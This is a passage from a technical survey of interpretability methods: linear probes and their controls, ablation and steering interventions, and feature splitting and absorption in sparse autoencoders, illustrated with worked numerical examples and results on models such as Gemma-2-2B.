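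Some probes have their own hidden layer, which lets them find properties that no hyperplane can separate. But the probe itself may compute the property. Barez and colleagues cite work showing that a flexible enough mapping can match even a randomly initialised network to any proposed account of how it works. They recommend the simplest probe that works.

### Cover's theorem

A perfect fit to the training data is no evidence of a feature, because in a layer with many neurons a hyperplane can separate almost any small set of points from the rest. Thomas Cover counted the possibilities in 1965. Take N points in d dimensions in general position, which means that no hyperplane contains more than d of them. There are 2^N ways to mark every point 0 or 1. The number of these labellings that a hyperplane with an offset can separate is

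2 × [C(N − 1, 0) + C(N − 1, 1) + … + C(N − 1, d)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Three points in a plane give 2 × (1 + 2 + 1) = 8, which is every labelling. Four points give 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 out of 16. If the four points are the corners of a square, the two failures are the labellings that put opposite corners together, as in the class "exactly one is on".

When N is at most d + 1, the bracket contains every term from C(N − 1, 0) to C(N − 1, N − 1), which add up to 2^(N − 1), so a hyperplane can separate all the labellings. When N is 2(d + 1), the bracket contains exactly half of the terms and, by symmetry, half of their total. In a layer with 4,096 neurons, a hyperplane can therefore separate any labelling of up to 4,097 points, and half of all labellings of 8,194 points. The separable share falls sharply around that number, from about 98 per cent of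 labellings at 8,000 points to about 1 per cent at 8,400.

*Injectivity of ReLU networks* (Maillard, Bandeira and colleagues, 2024) describes how the transition becomes a sharp threshold at two points per dimension as the number of dimensions grows without limit. So a researcher with 4,000 photographs and 4,096 neurons can fit a probe that perfectly separates the dog photographs from the rest, and can do the same for a set of photographs picked by coin toss.

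A stricter measure of fit has the same problem. In *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) consider only boundaries that keep every member of a class on one side, and count the fewest non-members that such a boundary can leave on that side. This is close to what a shared feature requires. But with 4,097 points or fewer in general position, the count is zero for any class, however its members are chosen.

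Wei and colleagues prove that their measure stays the same when a layer only computes weighted sums and adds constants, as long as no information is lost. This makes the measure useful for comparing layers. If a class is easier to separate at one layer than at the layer before, a nonlinear step such as ReLU must have caused the change.

### New inputs, arbitrary labels and new subclasses

The simplest way to rule out memorisation of individual inputs is to test the probe on photographs it didn't see in training, because a probe trained on labels assigned by coin toss will be right about half the time on new photographs.

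A linear probe's high accuracy on new photographs doesn't rule out memorisation of subclasses. Suppose the photographs show 100 breeds of dog and each breed forms a tight cluster in a 4,096-dimensional layer. The probe then has only about 100 points to fit, and a hyperplane can separate any group of breeds from the others. New photographs fall into the same clusters, so the probe will do well on them even if we picked the group of breeds at random.

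In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a way to check whether a language probe is memorizing a label for each word. They trained probes to predict the part of speech of each word in a sentence. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random label that stayed the same in every context, so a probe could do well only by memorizing the labels. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, and a high value means that memorization is unlikely to explain the result. On parts of speech, linear probes were about as accurate as probes with hidden layers, but more selective.

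Low selectivity is harder to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probing method that scored 74.48 per cent on randomly assigned part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it was the least selective method in the comparison, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't contain the answers to a random task. Activations usually contain the word's identity, so a probe needs little capacity of its own to look up the word's random label.

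A control is most informative when it isolates one alternative explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will recover the correct answer when the researchers copy it into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by using position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, to measure how well a probe can score from position alone. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. All 50 probes at the main layers scored higher than the shuffled control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so their predictions relied on more than position.

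*Refit the Probe* (2026) reports an even clearer difference in small networks that track a running state, such as whether a count is odd or even. On the odd-or-even task, probes for the real state were right at least 99.97 per cent of the time. Control probes, trained after the researchers swapped whole label sequences between inputs, were right between 49.8 and 50.2 per cent of the time.

For a class with subclasses, such as dogs, a suitable control is to train the probe on random groups of breeds. If it can't learn those groups, its success on dogs can't come from memorising breeds. But if the layer separates breeds well, the probe will learn both, and its accuracy won't show whether dogs share a feature. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how easily a probe extracts a property, using a score that counts the probe's complexity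 as well as its errors.

A linear probe can pick out a group more easily, with smaller weights, when the group's members share a feature. Suppose that 90 dog breeds each activate a separate neuron with strength 1 and that other animals activate none of these neurons. The shortest weight vector that gives all 90 breeds a score of 1 has a length of √90, or about 9.5. A random group of 90 kinds of animal, each with its own neuron, would need a vector of the same length. If all dogs also activate one further neuron with strength 1, the shortest vector puts nearly all its weight on that neuron and has a length of about 1.

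In the same two networks, the probe scores breeds left out of its training differently. It gives a new breed 0 in the network where each breed has only its own neuron, and 0.99 in the network where all dogs also share a neuron. A probe that transfers to unseen subclasses therefore cannot have only combined separate features of the groups it was trained on. This is also why such tests matter for probes meant to detect deception.

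A probe may transfer to a new breed even if the network has no shared dog feature, because the new breed resembles one in the training set or because all the dog photographs have grass in them. Failure to transfer doesn't prove that the shared feature is absent, since the probe may have relied on details of the training breeds when a more general direction was available.

None of these tests can distinguish a shared feature from separate cues that the network combines only in the readout, because a linear probe computes a weighted sum, just as the readout does. If dogs share many weak cues, the probe can add them up itself and pass every test, even if the network doesn't combine them before the readout.

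### Three directions that are easy to confuse

"The direction" for a property can mean three things. It can mean the direction that best separates the classes, which is the weight vector of a good probe. It can mean the direction in which activations vary most, which is the first principal component and doesn't depend on the labels. Or it can mean the direction the network adds to the activation vector when the property is present.

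The direction that separates two classes can be perpendicular to the first principal component. Suppose two dogs have the activation vectors (3, 1) and (−3, 1), and two ships have (3, −1) and (−3, −1). The vertical axis separates the dogs from the ships perfectly. But the variance is 9 along the horizontal axis and 1 along the vertical axis, so the first principal component is horizontal. It accounts for 90 per cent of the variance, yet a plot of it would hide the feature because the dogs and ships have the same horizontal values.

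The principal component also depends on whether the researcher first subtracts the average activation vector. *Artificial Neural Networks* (Mehlig, 2019), a set of lecture notes, gives an example with the points (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Without subtraction, the direction with the largest average squared projection is (1, 1), which points from the origin to the average. After subtraction, it is (−1, 1), which is perpendicular to the first direction.

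It may seem that the best place to read a property must be the direction in which the network writes it. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, prove that the two can be almost perpendicular. In their model, feature i has a strength zᵢ and a writing vector aᵢ, and the activation vector is the sum

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

A probe vector pᵢ reads feature i correctly if pᵢ·aᵢ is close to 1 and pᵢ·aⱼ is close to 0 for every other feature j, where aᵢ is the writing vector of feature i. The probe must therefore be nearly perpendicular to the other features' writing vectors, but it needn't point in the same direction as aᵢ.

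Garg and colleagues illustrate this with features for "cat" and "happy". With numbers chosen to exaggerate the effect, the vectors could be:

| Feature | Writing vector | Probe vector |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | (1, −10) |
| happy | (10, 1) | (0, 1) |

Each probe gives 1 for its own feature and 0 for the other, so both readings are exact. But the angle between the two cat vectors is about 84 degrees, while the two writing vectors are less than 6 degrees apart.

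The general proof starts with many nearly perpendicular vectors of length 1. Each feature uses one of them, c, as both its writing vector and its probe vector. The proof then adds λ times a common vector a* to every writing vector and λ times a different common vector p* to every probe vector. These additions hardly affect the readings, because a* and p* are nearly perpendicular to each other and to all the original vectors. The cosine between a feature's writing and probe vectors is now about 1/(1 + λ²), which is 0.1 when λ is 3. For the same λ, the cosine between the writing vectors of two different features is about 0.9.

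This proves that such an arrangement is possible, but it doesn't show that trained networks use it. Garg and colleagues also prove that the arrangement is impossible when the vectors are short. If the readings are exact and no writing or probe vector is longer than γ, the cosine between a feature's two vectors is at least 1/γ². When γ is 1, the two vectors must be identical.

A linear probe can fail even when the network represents every feature as a direction. If at most k features are active at once, the number of neurons needed for a fixed accuracy grows roughly with k² for a linear probe, but roughly with k for a nonlinear method. A layer can therefore be large enough to store its features but too small for linear probes to read them accurately.

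### Removing, adding and swapping

As in the neutrino network, a property that a probe can read may have no effect on the output. Joshi and colleagues explain how this could happen with refusal, a language model's tendency to turn down requests. If a layer's activations predict refusal, an earlier layer may have computed some other property that affects both the activations and refusal. Changing the activations can show that they influence refusal in the tested conditions, but not that they are the only mechanism or that the result will hold for new kinds of prompt.

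The simplest intervention removes a direction. To remove the probe direction w, a researcher replaces h with

h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

and leaves the rest of the network to run as usual. The probe's weighted sum is then zero for every input. If the network's dog logit depended on that sum, the logit should change too.

This formula uses one direction both to measure the feature and to subtract it, which causes trouble when writing and reading differ. In the example with "cat" and "happy", a text about a happy cat has the activation vector (11, 1). Removing the part along the cat's probe vector gives about (10.99, 1.10). The cat reading is then 0, but the happy reading has risen by a tenth. Removing the part along the cat's writing vector gives (0, 1), which changes the cat reading from 1 to −10. To remove only "cat", we have to measure it with the probe vector and subtract it along the writing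 vector:

h − (p·h) a = (11, 1) − 1 × (1, 0) = (10, 1)

That is exactly the activation vector for a happy text without a cat.

Adding a direction tests whether it can produce the behaviour. The writing vector is the right direction to add because adding (1, 0) raises the cat reading by 1 and doesn't change the happy reading. Adding the probe vector (1, −10) would raise the cat reading by 101 and lower the happy reading by 10. Barez and colleagues describe two common choices of direction, the weights of a probe and the average activation vector with the property minus the average without it. In Garg and colleagues' model, that difference equals the writing vector if other features are equally common in both sets of texts. If the texts about cats are happier than the others, the difference also includes some of the writing vector for "happy".

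Swapping copies part of the activation vector from one input's run into another's. Its advantage is that the network does produce the copied value, whereas zero or a large added vector may be unlike anything it normally computes. Barez and colleagues describe a version that copies only the part of the vector along a probe's direction. If the second input then gets the first input's label, the network uses what the probe found.

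For a class with subclasses, the most informative swap is between members of different subclasses. Copying the value of a shared dog feature from a greyhound to a terrier should leave the "dog" label unchanged, but copying the value of a terrier detector should remove that label, because the detector is inactive for greyhounds.

### Necessary and sufficient

Barez and colleagues call a set of components necessary for a behaviour if removing the set weakens the behaviour, and sufficient if the set reproduces the behaviour when all other components take their activations from a different, uninformative input. They report that the circuits researchers find are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explain 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in behaviour.

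Showing that a feature is sufficient for a label doesn't establish that all members of the class share it. Switching on a terrier detector while the network processes a photograph of a ship may well produce the label "dog", as switching on a feature for all dogs would. Testing whether the feature is necessary is more useful, provided that the researcher tests each subclass. In the two-unit network for "exactly one is on", each unit is sufficient for the label but necessary for only one of the two kinds of input that receive it.

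Redundancy complicates the test for necessity. Suppose that every dog activates two neurons, each with strength 1, and the network labels an input "dog" when their sum exceeds 0.5. Removing either neuron leaves a sum of 1, so the label stays, but removing both eliminates it. Each neuron is active for every dog and sufficient for the label, but neither is necessary. A researcher who removed them one at a time would wrongly conclude that the network used neither.

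For this reason, Barez and colleagues warn that unchanged behaviour after a removal doesn't show that the network ignores the information. *Refit the Probe* makes this point in its subtitle, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test" (ablation means removal). Training a new probe after the removal is a useful check. If the new probe succeeds, the information is still there and later layers may be using it. Iterative nullspace projection repeats these steps, removing one direction at a time until a linear probe can no longer detect the property. Each round may also remove other information, so a drop in performance is harder to interpret after many rounds.

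Averages can hide the difference between a shared feature and a disjunction. Suppose removing one component lowers every dog's logit by 2, while removing another lowers it by 4 for half of the dogs and by 0 for the rest. The average effect is 2 in both cases. Barez and colleagues recommend also reporting coverage, the fraction of inputs for which the effect exceeds some minimum. With a minimum of 1, coverage is 100 per cent for the first component and 50 per cent for the second. A shared feature should have coverage close to 100 per cent, unless a redundant pathway compensates for its removal.

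### Single neurons compared with subspaces

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, tested whether two functions that look entangled in a network's individual neurons are separate in combinations of neurons. A subspace is the set of all activation vectors that can be made by combining a chosen group of directions. They divided a layer's activation space into one subspace for each function and a remainder, in three ways. The strictest assigns each neuron to one part. A looser one first rotates the space, so the parts can lie along any directions at right angles to each other. The loosest also allows other angles.

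Their standard of evidence is a double dissociation, in which removing one part harms only one function and removing another part harms only a second function. They score it as the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended drops, with a minimum of zero.

The clearest test used ten small recurrent networks, which process an input step by step and carry an activation vector of 256 units from each step to the next. Each network received noisy evidence about motion and colour, together with a cue that told it which of the two to report. Assigning neurons to the two functions gave scores near zero, and so did rotation. The loosest method gave 0.28 with 15 dimensions for each function. The effects of removal on accuracy, in per cent, were:

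| Part removed | Motion task | Colour task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2 | 87.2 |
| Motion subspace | 50.8 | 83.6 |
| Colour subspace | 84.6 | 55.8 |
| Remainder | 72.4 | 72.0 |

Removing the motion subspace reduced accuracy at reporting motion almost to 50 per cent, the level expected from guessing. Removing the remainder harmed both tasks about equally, which suggests that the remainder contains information that both tasks use or that duplicates information in their own subspaces.

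Saha and colleagues also found the single direction that best predicted the strength of the motion evidence, and another for colour. These explained 77 and 76 per cent of the variation, but removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. A direction can therefore predict a property well without being necessary for the behaviour that depends on that property, though many researchers would accept predictions this good as finding the features.

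Since a flexible method might create a separation that isn't in the network, Saha and colleagues ran controls. For each network, they tried 100 random transformations that stretch the space by the same amounts as the learned one, and these scored 0.0009 on average. Learning the transformation from shuffled labels gave a score of 0.010. In other recurrent networks, trained on eleven tasks, the method separated two unrelated tasks with scores of up to 0.70, but pairs of tasks with overlapping computations never scored above 0.052.

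For image classifiers and language models, the evidence is weaker because the researchers only checked which inputs lay close together in each subspace, without removing anything and observing the model's behaviour. In Swin-Base, an image classifier, an image's neighbours in the style subspace were 16 times as likely to share its artistic style as its neighbours in the content subspace. When the method could only assign whole neurons, the ratio was 1.1. Grammar and meaning separated similarly in language models, but the method largely failed to separate content from style in the ResNet family of image classifiers.

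The method also failed to separate content from category, the test closest to looking for a feature shared by a class, although it had separated content from style. Saha and colleagues used pictures of ten digits in 100 styles and tried to find one subspace for a picture's exact content and another for the digit it shows. When they tested the two subspaces on stylised photographs, both were nearly equally good at finding pictures with the same content.

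Saha and colleagues expected this failure because the exact content of a picture determines its category. A subspace that identifies the content must also carry the category, so a double dissociation is impossible. But a network can have a shared category feature without a double dissociation. In the stripe network with neuron C, removing C destroys the class but leaves the two stripe detectors intact, while removing the detectors also destroys the class. A test for a shared category feature should therefore check only whether removing the feature destroys the category and spares the content, and not require the reverse.

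A successful separation would not have proved that the members of a category share a feature, either. A 15-dimensional subspace could contain 15 separate subclass detectors, and removing the whole subspace would take the label away from every member even if they shared no single feature.

### What each test would show

The table gives the expected results for three idealised classes without redundant pathways. In the pooled and disjunctive classes, nothing combines the detectors before the readout. "One detector" means the shared feature in the first class, the detector for one weak cue in the pooled class, and the detector for one subclass in the disjunctive class.

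| Test | Shared feature | Pooled cues | Disjunctive class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on new inputs from familiar subclasses | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Probe for the class, compared with one for a random group of subclasses | easier to train | easier to train | about equally hard to train |
| Probe on unseen subclasses | succeeds | succeeds if they have enough of the usual cues | fails |
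| Remove one detector | every member loses the label | most members keep the label, with slightly lower logits | one subclass loses the label |
| Switch on one detector in a non-member | the label appears | the label rarely appears | the label appears |
| Copy one detector's value from a member of another subclass | the label stays | the label usually stays | the label disappears |

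## How sparse autoencoders split one class into many parts

Unlike a probe, which can only find properties that researchers already have labels for, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its dictionary of latents from the network's activations alone. Researchers work out afterwards what each latent responds to. SAE training can split a class across several latents even when the network represents the whole class with one direction, so the absence of a latent that responds to every member doesn't show that the class has no shared feature.

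### The training objective

For an activation vector h, an SAE computes

z = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)
ĥ = W₂z + b₂

The list z contains the activation of every latent, and each latent has its own direction, a column of W₂. The reconstruction ĥ adds up these directions, each multiplied by its latent's activation, plus the constant b₂. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The squared distance is the reconstruction error. The rest is a sparsity penalty, and λ sets how much it counts.

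SAEs are meant to have few active latents, but most small changes to the weights leave the number of active latents unchanged, so training can't reduce it step by step. As Barez and colleagues explain, SAEs therefore penalise the total activation. Most also fix the length of every latent's direction at 1. Otherwise an SAE could halve all the activations and double the length of every direction, which would halve the penalty without making anything sparser. TopK SAEs instead have no penalty and keep only the k largest activations for each input. Batch TopK SAEs keep an average of k per input.

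To label a latent, researchers collect the inputs that activate it most and name what these inputs have in common, often with the help of a language model.

### Splitting

In splitting, one general latent in a small dictionary becomes several specific latents in a larger one. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that is replaced by separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks. The direction for punctuation is then part of each specific latent's direction, but no latent represents it alone. The paper also cites a finding that when the dictionary doubled in size, only a third of the larger dictionary's latents represented new concepts.

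A short calculation shows why a class with a shared feature can split. Suppose that a network represents every dog with the same direction v, plus α times a direction r for its breed. All these directions have length 1 and are at right angles. If each active latent costs λ, a single dog can be encoded in three ways:

| Active latents | Reconstruction error | Sparsity cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
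| One for all dogs, along v | α² | λ | α² + λ |
| One for all dogs and one for the breed | 0 | 2λ | 2λ |
| One for the breed, along v + αr | 0 | λ | λ |

Using the breed latent alone always gives the lowest loss, so a latent for dogs in general does not lower the loss of an SAE that has room for every breed.

The result can change when an input contains several members of a family at once. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, compare one general latent with k specific ones when k members are present. The general latent costs λ + α²k and the specific latents cost λk, so the general one is cheaper when

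λ > α²k/(k − 1)

With three members and α = 0.5, that happens when λ exceeds 0.375, but it never happens with one member. Whether a dictionary contains a latent for the whole class therefore depends partly on λ and on how often members appear together, neither of which is part of how the network represents the class.

### Why absorption lowers the penalty

In absorption, the general latent remains but stops firing on some inputs, where a more specific latent fires instead. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named the effect in *A is for Absorption* (2024) and proved that the sparsity penalty favours it.

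Suppose that the network represents "starts with S" with a direction p and the word "short" with a direction s, at right angles and both of length 1. Other S words have the activation vector p, and "short" has p + s. Two dictionaries can reconstruct both vectors exactly:

| | Without absorption | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| General latent detects | p | p − s |
| General latent adds | p | p |
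| "Short" latent detects | s | s |
| "Short" latent adds | s | p + s |
| Activations for other S words | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Activations for "short" | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Total activation for "short" | 2 | 1 |

With absorption, the general latent does not activate on "short" because (p − s)·(p + s) = 0. The reconstruction stays just as accurate because the "short" latent now adds p as well as s. If 20 per cent of inputs are other S words and 5 per cent are "short", the average total activation falls from 0.30 to 0.25. If absorption is partial, and the "short" latent adds only a fraction δ of p, the total activation for "short" is 2 − δ, so the penalty falls as δ increases.

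The direction p + s has a length of √2, so an SAE that fixes all lengths at 1 needs an activation of √2 (about 1.41) for "short", which is still less than 2. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *C2R* that TopK SAEs have the same bias. Absorption uses one of the k active latents instead of two, which leaves one free to represent something else.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data built from four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when a specific feature occurred only together with a general one, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific latent. Even when the specific feature appeared without the general one 5 per cent of the time, the general latent's activation fell from 1.00 to 0.67 whenever both were present.

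### The "starts with S" latent that missed "short"

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real language models using a task with an unambiguous answer, naming the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer model, a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the activation vectors at the new word, then looked for the SAE latent whose encoder direction was closest to each probe's. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection, and each had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

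No SAE's latents matched the probes on F1 score, which combines precision (the share of a latent's activations that are correct) with recall (the share of the letter's words that activate it). The letter latents had high precision and low recall in SAEs with few active latents per input, and low precision and high recall in SAEs with many.

Latent 6510 in layer 3 had an F1 score of 0.81 for words that start with S. It fired on most such words but not on "short", although the probe classified "short" correctly and the model could name its first letter. Latent 1085 fired on "short" and variants such as "SHORT".

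Latent 1085's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But on "short", latent 1085 was about five times as active as latent 6510 usually was, so it added a similar amount along the probe's direction.

Chanin and colleagues then tested whether the model used this contribution. They measured the logit of the correct letter minus the average logit of the other letters. Removing latent 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6, while removing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. After they removed the probe's direction from latent 1085, removing the rest of the latent had no significant effect. The model therefore recognised the S in "short" from the part of the latent along the probe's direction.

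To measure how common absorption was, they looked for words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the letter's main latents. They counted such a word as absorbed if one other latent had by far the largest effect on the answer and a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe classified correctly.

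Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones and others trained for the study on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents. The measure probably underestimates absorption because it misses partial cases and those in which several latents absorb the feature together. It also can't detect absorption after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then attention has copied the letter to the position where the model answers.

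One SAE also showed ordinary splitting, with separate latents for "l" and "L". This is easier to deal with than absorption, because a researcher can find both latents and combine them, whereas the words missing from an absorbed latent follow no obvious pattern.

### Variants that reduce absorption

Matryoshka SAEs nest small dictionaries inside larger ones. Bussmann and colleagues trained one with 65,536 latents in which the first 2,048 also had to reconstruct the activations on their own, as did the first 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720. A small dictionary has too few latents to give every word its own, so its general latents have to cover the words that lack one.

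They compared this design with a Batch TopK SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 40 active latents in both. The absorption rate on the first-letter task fell from 0.49 to 0.05, and the average number of latents per letter fell from three to one. However, the variance explained by the reconstruction also fell, from 72 to 70 per cent, and training took about 50 per cent longer.

The difference also appeared in a small model trained on children's stories. A dictionary of 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". With 1,000 latents, "Lily" and "Sue" had their own latents, and the general latent no longer fired on them. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had separate latents for the two names, but its general latent still fired on them.

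*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes a different fault in small dictionaries. When an SAE has fewer latents than there are features, it can lower its reconstruction error by mixing correlated features into one latent. One test used a single latent and two features, a general one and a specific one that accompanied it a fifth of the time. The latent's cosine similarity with the specific feature was about a quarter of its cosine similarity with the general one. When the two features tended not to occur together, the latent contained a negative amount of the other feature.

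This mixing, called hedging, was worst in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer but still occurred at 65,536. The inner dictionaries of a Matryoshka SAE are small, so it has less absorption but more hedging. For example, a general latent for dogs could contain some of the direction for a common breed.

Jin and colleagues instead changed the penalty so that it compares inputs with each other. Suppose that a batch contains 100 S words, five of which are "short". For each latent, take the square root of the sum of its squared activations over the batch, then add up the results for the two latents:

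| | Ordinary penalty | Penalty across the batch |
|---|---|---|
| Without absorption | 100 + 5 = 105 | √100 + √5 ≈ 12.2 |
| With absorption | 95 + 5√2 ≈ 102 | √95 + √10 ≈ 12.9 |

Absorption lowers the ordinary penalty but raises the penalty across the batch. Jin and colleagues apply this new penalty only to pairs of latents with similar directions, so that it doesn't merge unrelated ones. Their proof that the penalty prevents absorption depends on a condition that held for 88 per cent of the absorbing pairs they checked.

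In tests on Gemma-2-2B, adding the new penalty to a Batch TopK SAE reduced both absorption and splitting, with no loss of reconstruction quality. It also reduced them more than OrtSAE did, an earlier method that penalises similar directions. Matryoshka SAEs had even less absorption but reconstructed the activations less well.

None of these changes makes a dictionary unique. Barez and colleagues report that two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their latents. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to find latents that recur when training is repeated. They repeatedly trained a Matryoshka SAE with 65,536 latents, kept the latents that mattered most for the model's predictions, and restarted training with only the encoder directions of those latents fixed. They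 did this for seven rounds, and 197 latents were selected in both of the last two.

### Missing latents and misleading latents

A class that looks split in a dictionary may still have a single direction in the network. For example, the dictionary put "short" in a separate latent from the other S words, but the model still used the probe's direction for it. This wasn't guaranteed, because layer 3 is far from the readout and later layers could have used a different direction for "short". In that case, removing the rest of latent 1085 would still have had a large effect.

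Comparing the latents with each other may not reveal what they share. Suppose the latent for another S word also has a cosine of 0.12 with the probe, and the two latents have nothing else in common. Their cosine with each other is 0.12 × 0.12, or about 0.014. Two random directions in this layer, which has about 2,300 dimensions, typically have a cosine of about 0.02 or −0.02, so the latents would look unrelated. A researcher therefore needs to compare each latent with a probe for the whole class and test whether the network uses the part they share.

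Zhang and colleagues tried a related intervention on Pythia-160m, a small language model. They added the common direction of a family of words, such as kinds of fruit, to the model's activations. This raised the logit for the family's name relative to others, and subtracting the direction lowered it. Adding a single member's direction instead raised the logit by the same median amount. We would expect this if each member's direction contains the family's direction, but separate routes from each member to the family's name could have the same effect.

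A sparse autoencoder can split a class into one latent per subclass whether or not the network has a shared feature for the whole class. Finding no single latent for the class therefore leaves the question open, and only tests on the network can answer it.

A latent can miss members of a class even when its label seems clear. The inputs that activate latent 6510 most all start with S, so a researcher who reads only those would label it "starts with S". The latent doesn't fire on "short", but the researcher wouldn't see this because the list contains only inputs on which the latent fires. To find such exceptions, a researcher has to start from members of the class and check whether the latent fires on each one.

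These exceptions also affect interventions. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the letter that Gemma-2-2B named by setting the original letter's latent to zero and switching on the latent for another letter. This often worked with the best SAEs, but the averages don't show how much the effect varied between words, from a complete change to none. Switching off a latent to remove a whole class could likewise miss some members.

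A latent with a clear meaning may not correspond to a feature that the network uses. Sparse autoencoders are trained to keep few latents active at once, so if red things are often triangles, an autoencoder may learn one latent for "red triangle" instead of separate latents for "red" and "triangle". Bussmann and colleagues call this feature composition, and point out that it can happen even when the network treats colour and shape as independent.

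### Splitting a neuron by its inputs

An SAE replaces a layer's activations with an approximation, so some of its latents may reflect the approximation more than the network. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by splitting neurons in image models into subunits that add up exactly to the original neuron.

Suppose that a neuron computes 2a + 2b + c from three units in the previous layer, where a responds to dogs, b to violins and c to both. When the active units have strength 1, their contributions for a dog are (2, 0, 1), and for a violin (0, 2, 1). DUNE collects the image patches that activate the neuron most, calculates the contributions for each patch, and groups patches with similar contributions. It then gives each group a subunit. Inputs that matter mainly to one group go to that subunit, and the subunits share the others equally:

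dog subunit = 2a + c/2
violin subunit = 2b + c/2

An image of a dog activates the subunits with strengths 2.5 and 0.5, which add up to the neuron's original value of 3. The subunits' weights always add up to the neuron's original weights, so their strengths add up to its original value for every image, including images DUNE never used.

Bağcı and colleagues measured how similarly DINOv2 represents the 100 images that most activate a unit. The average similarity score was 36.2 for the original neurons, 64.9 for the subunits and 56.9 for the best SAE. They also tested how well a single named concept predicted a unit's activation on new images. The scores were 10.5 for the neurons, 34.1 for the subunits and 33.0 for the best SAE. Classification accuracy stayed at 84.3 per cent with the subunits, but fell to 82.9 and 81.3 per cent with the SAEs that achieved those two best scores.

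The subunits didn't do best in every comparison. Three vision-language models picked sets of images from semi-NMF, an older way of factoring activations, as the more coherent more often than those from DUNE. DUNE also treats each neuron separately, so subunits of different neurons can duplicate each other. But suppressing the subunits for a particular object, such as a cake, removed it from a model's picture captions while preserving more of the other objects than suppressing whole neurons or SAE latents did.

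A neuron that responds to several kinds of image can thus be a sum of largely separate detectors in the previous layer, but later layers receive only the total. In the stripe example, neuron C computes ReLU(A + B), where A and B contribute (1, 0) for the top stripe and (0, 1) for the bottom one. DUNE's method would divide C into one subunit for each stripe, even though C is the feature that both stripes share.

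## Directions, subspaces and regions as accounts of a concept

An SAE returns a list of directions even if the members of a class form a ring or several separate clusters in activation space. Researchers have therefore proposed other shapes, each of which gives a different place to look for something the members share.

The table gives five of these accounts. In the formulas, h is a member's activation vector, excluding what other concepts in the same input add to it.

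| Account | Formula | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| One direction | w·h > c for members, w·h < c for non-members | No choice of w and c works on new inputs, or moving h along w doesn't change the concept in the output |
| Subspace | h = b + q₁u₁ + … + qₙuₙ, for any numbers q | A single number predicts and controls the concept equally well, or the numbers describe unrelated properties |
| Cone | h = a₁v₁ + … + aₙvₙ, with no a below zero | Doubling a member's vector, or adding two members' vectors, gives a non-member |
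| Polytope | h = p₁v₁ + … + pₙvₙ, with no p below zero and a total of 1 | A blend of members' vectors gives a non-member |
| Nearby regions | h = μ_k + W_k z + noise, for one of several regions k | Members fill the gaps between the regions, or the regions are no closer to each other than to those of other concepts |

### One direction

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks represent high-level concepts as directions. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, made it precise for concepts with two opposite values, such as male and female. They take each word's readout weights as a vector u and average the differences over many pairs of words:

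g = (1/n) × [(u_queen − u_king) + (u_woman − u_man) + …]

If the concept has a direction in this sense, pairs left out of the average should differ in roughly the same direction.

Park and colleagues point out that "linear" can also mean that a linear probe can read the concept, or that adding a fixed vector changes it in the output. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) states the last requirement as an inequality. For a direction v and a positive number α,

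P(attribute | h + αv) > P(attribute | h)

Angles between concept directions are harder to interpret, because the model's probabilities don't determine them. Suppose h = (h₁, h₂) and two words have readout vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles. If we replace h with (h₁ + h₂, h₂) and the readout vectors with (1, −1) and (0, 1), the logits are still h₁ and h₂, but the readout vectors are now 135 degrees apart.

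In their poster *Linear Representation Hypothesis & Geometry of LLMs*, Park and colleagues therefore measure angles with a causal inner product, chosen so that concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, are at right angles. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same.

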